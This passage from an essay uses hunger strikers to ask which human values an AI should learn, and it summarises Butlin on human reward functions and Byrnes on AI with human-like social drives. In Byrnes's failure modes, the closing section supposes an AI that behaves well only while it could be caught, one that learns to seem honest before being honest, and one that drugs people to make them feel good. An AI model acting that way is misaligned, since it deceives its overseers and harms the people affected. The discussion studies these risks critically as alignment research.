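Byrnes points out in the same online discussion that "human values" can mean everything people want, or what they would say if asked about their deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect. The hunger striker's values include bread and cheese in the first sense, but probably not in the second. Byrnes imagines that he and his brother both smoke and want to quit. He succeeds, while his brother keeps trying and smokes for the rest of his life. They have opposite values about smoking if we go by what they do, but the same values if we go by what they say. Similarly, a prisoner who gives up a hunger strike after two weeks may value the cause as much as one who dies.

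Lukas Gloor, another participant, explains how people come to put a goal before their own needs. He thinks people usually adopt goals because they help meet some need. A few of these become what he calls life goals, which people pursue even when doing so no longer meets the need. The part of them that plans and reasons now identifies more with the goal than with their needs. When people make such a choice, Gloor writes, they feel most satisfied with the decision at the moment they commit, but they don't necessarily predict that it will make them happiest. They also redescribe their options until the choice feels right, so that a cold, tiring ski trip becomes a chance to build resilience and a cosy weekend becomes laziness. Redescribing options helps people stick to their values, but it also helps them rationalise.

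Gloor thinks that whether an urge is a bias or a fundamental value depends on the person's other motives and how he sees himself. For a hunger striker who has built his identity around the cause, hunger would then be an obstacle. Rigoli's theory also favours the striker's conviction over his hunger, because it defines ultimate values as the ones a person would pursue if no cues were influencing him.

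But the striker also learns something from hunger about what his decision involves, which he couldn't fully know when he made his vow on a full stomach. By the eighth week, though, he may be too confused to decide anything. The best evidence of what he wants is probably what he says in between, when he knows what starving is like and can still think clearly. Even that isn't conclusive, since a severely depressed man can calmly insist that he deserves to die.

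If the hunger striker is not depressed and says clearly that he will go on, an observer may conclude that he would rather starve than give in, but not that starving is good for him. The courier can say without contradiction that her death is terrible for her and that she chooses it for her friends. A choice also shows a preference only among the available options. The Maze strikers had said they would stop if they got their demands, so they presumably would have preferred to win and live.

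Knowing only what someone chose is also not enough to predict how he would respond to a new offer. Sotala illustrates this with a traditional rule of American law that gave landowners unlimited ownership of the air above their land. Aeroplanes made this impractical, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. To predict whether landowners would mind, one would need to know why they wanted to control the air. Similarly, a negotiator would need to know why a striker was refusing food to guess whether granting three of the five demands would be enough.

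A doctor can therefore respect a hunger striker's refusal without believing that death is good for him. The families who asked for treatment in 1981 also didn't have to doubt that their sons meant what they said.

### Human rewards as a model for AI

Researchers who want AI systems to learn what people value and act on it have to decide which of a person's values the system should learn. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, lists several possibilities, including people's choices, their desires and beliefs about what is good, and the value estimates of learning theory. He looks most closely at the human reward function, which he understands as an innate disposition to treat some things as rewarding during learning. He considers it fundamental because people learn their other values from it, and what they learn depends on their circumstances. He judges any candidate by whether a life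 that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

The reward function does fairly well on this test. A life high in reward would include plenty of food and little injury or illness. If social rewards require real friends and family, it would include those too. Butlin mainly worries that such a life might lack things like knowledge and achievement, but he points to theories on which progress in learning is itself rewarding.

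He also gives reasons for pessimism. On one interpretation of reinforcement learning, the agent is something inside the brain that receives reward signals, so electrically stimulating the brain could produce a high-scoring life. If reward is simply pleasure, a machine that supplied pleasant illusions could do the same. People may also have several reward functions for different kinds of learning, or none at all if reinforcement learning is the wrong model.

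Butlin's candidates conflict in the case of a hunger striker. A system that followed his innate rewards would have a strong reason to feed him, although his need for his comrades' respect might count against it. A system that followed his stated convictions would help him fast. Butlin's test seems to count against the convictions, because a man who acts on them dies at 27. But the courier's case shows a limit of that test, since an assistant that cared only about what was good for her would probably advise her to name her friends.

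Byrnes also starts from human rewards, but asks how they would affect an AI's behavior. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does and could become far more powerful than people. With sympathy reward alone, it would want everyone to feel good, and might strap people to tables and put them on heroin drips. He hopes approval reward would counteract this by making the AI proud of being honest, following social norms and respecting what people want. He would leave out the rewards for provoking enemies and seeing them suffer.

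Byrnes discusses three ways in which this could fail:

- The machine might care about the wrong beings. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- It might behave well only as long as it could get caught, and stop when it became powerful enough to get away with anything.
- Its desire for people to feel good might gradually defeat its respect for norms, for example by slowly changing the norms themselves.

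He thinks the last problem may be solvable in principle. An extremely strong sympathy reward would override everything else and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so some strength in between might work, but nobody knows what it is.

Byrnes also thinks it matters how the machine comes to be proud of honesty. If this pride came from wanting a particular person's approval, the machine would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest earns approval. He would rather let the pride grow out of a delight in understanding, like the mathematician's pride in her work. Such a machine would want to find out the truth and tell people, even if they didn't want to hear it. Byrnes expects this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse.

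Hunger strikers give this approach some support, since they show that a mind shaped partly by social rewards can keep a commitment for weeks despite suffering and a family's pleas to stop. But they are weak evidence about the case Byrnes worries about, a machine that nobody can resist. Sands kept his word while locked in a cell, and he might have acted differently with power over everyone else.

A machine as stubborn as a hunger striker would also be dangerous if its commitment were slightly wrong. Byrnes sees a dilemma for its designers: if they permanently fix some of its values, such as opposition to torture, it can't grow morally and may cope badly with new technologies and ideas, but if they leave its values open, they can't foresee what it will want. He leans towards leaving them open, as they are in people, and relying on the machine to look ahead and protect the values that matter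 most to it. A hunger striker who asks a guard to take his food tray away protects his values this way, but he would do the same for a bad cause.
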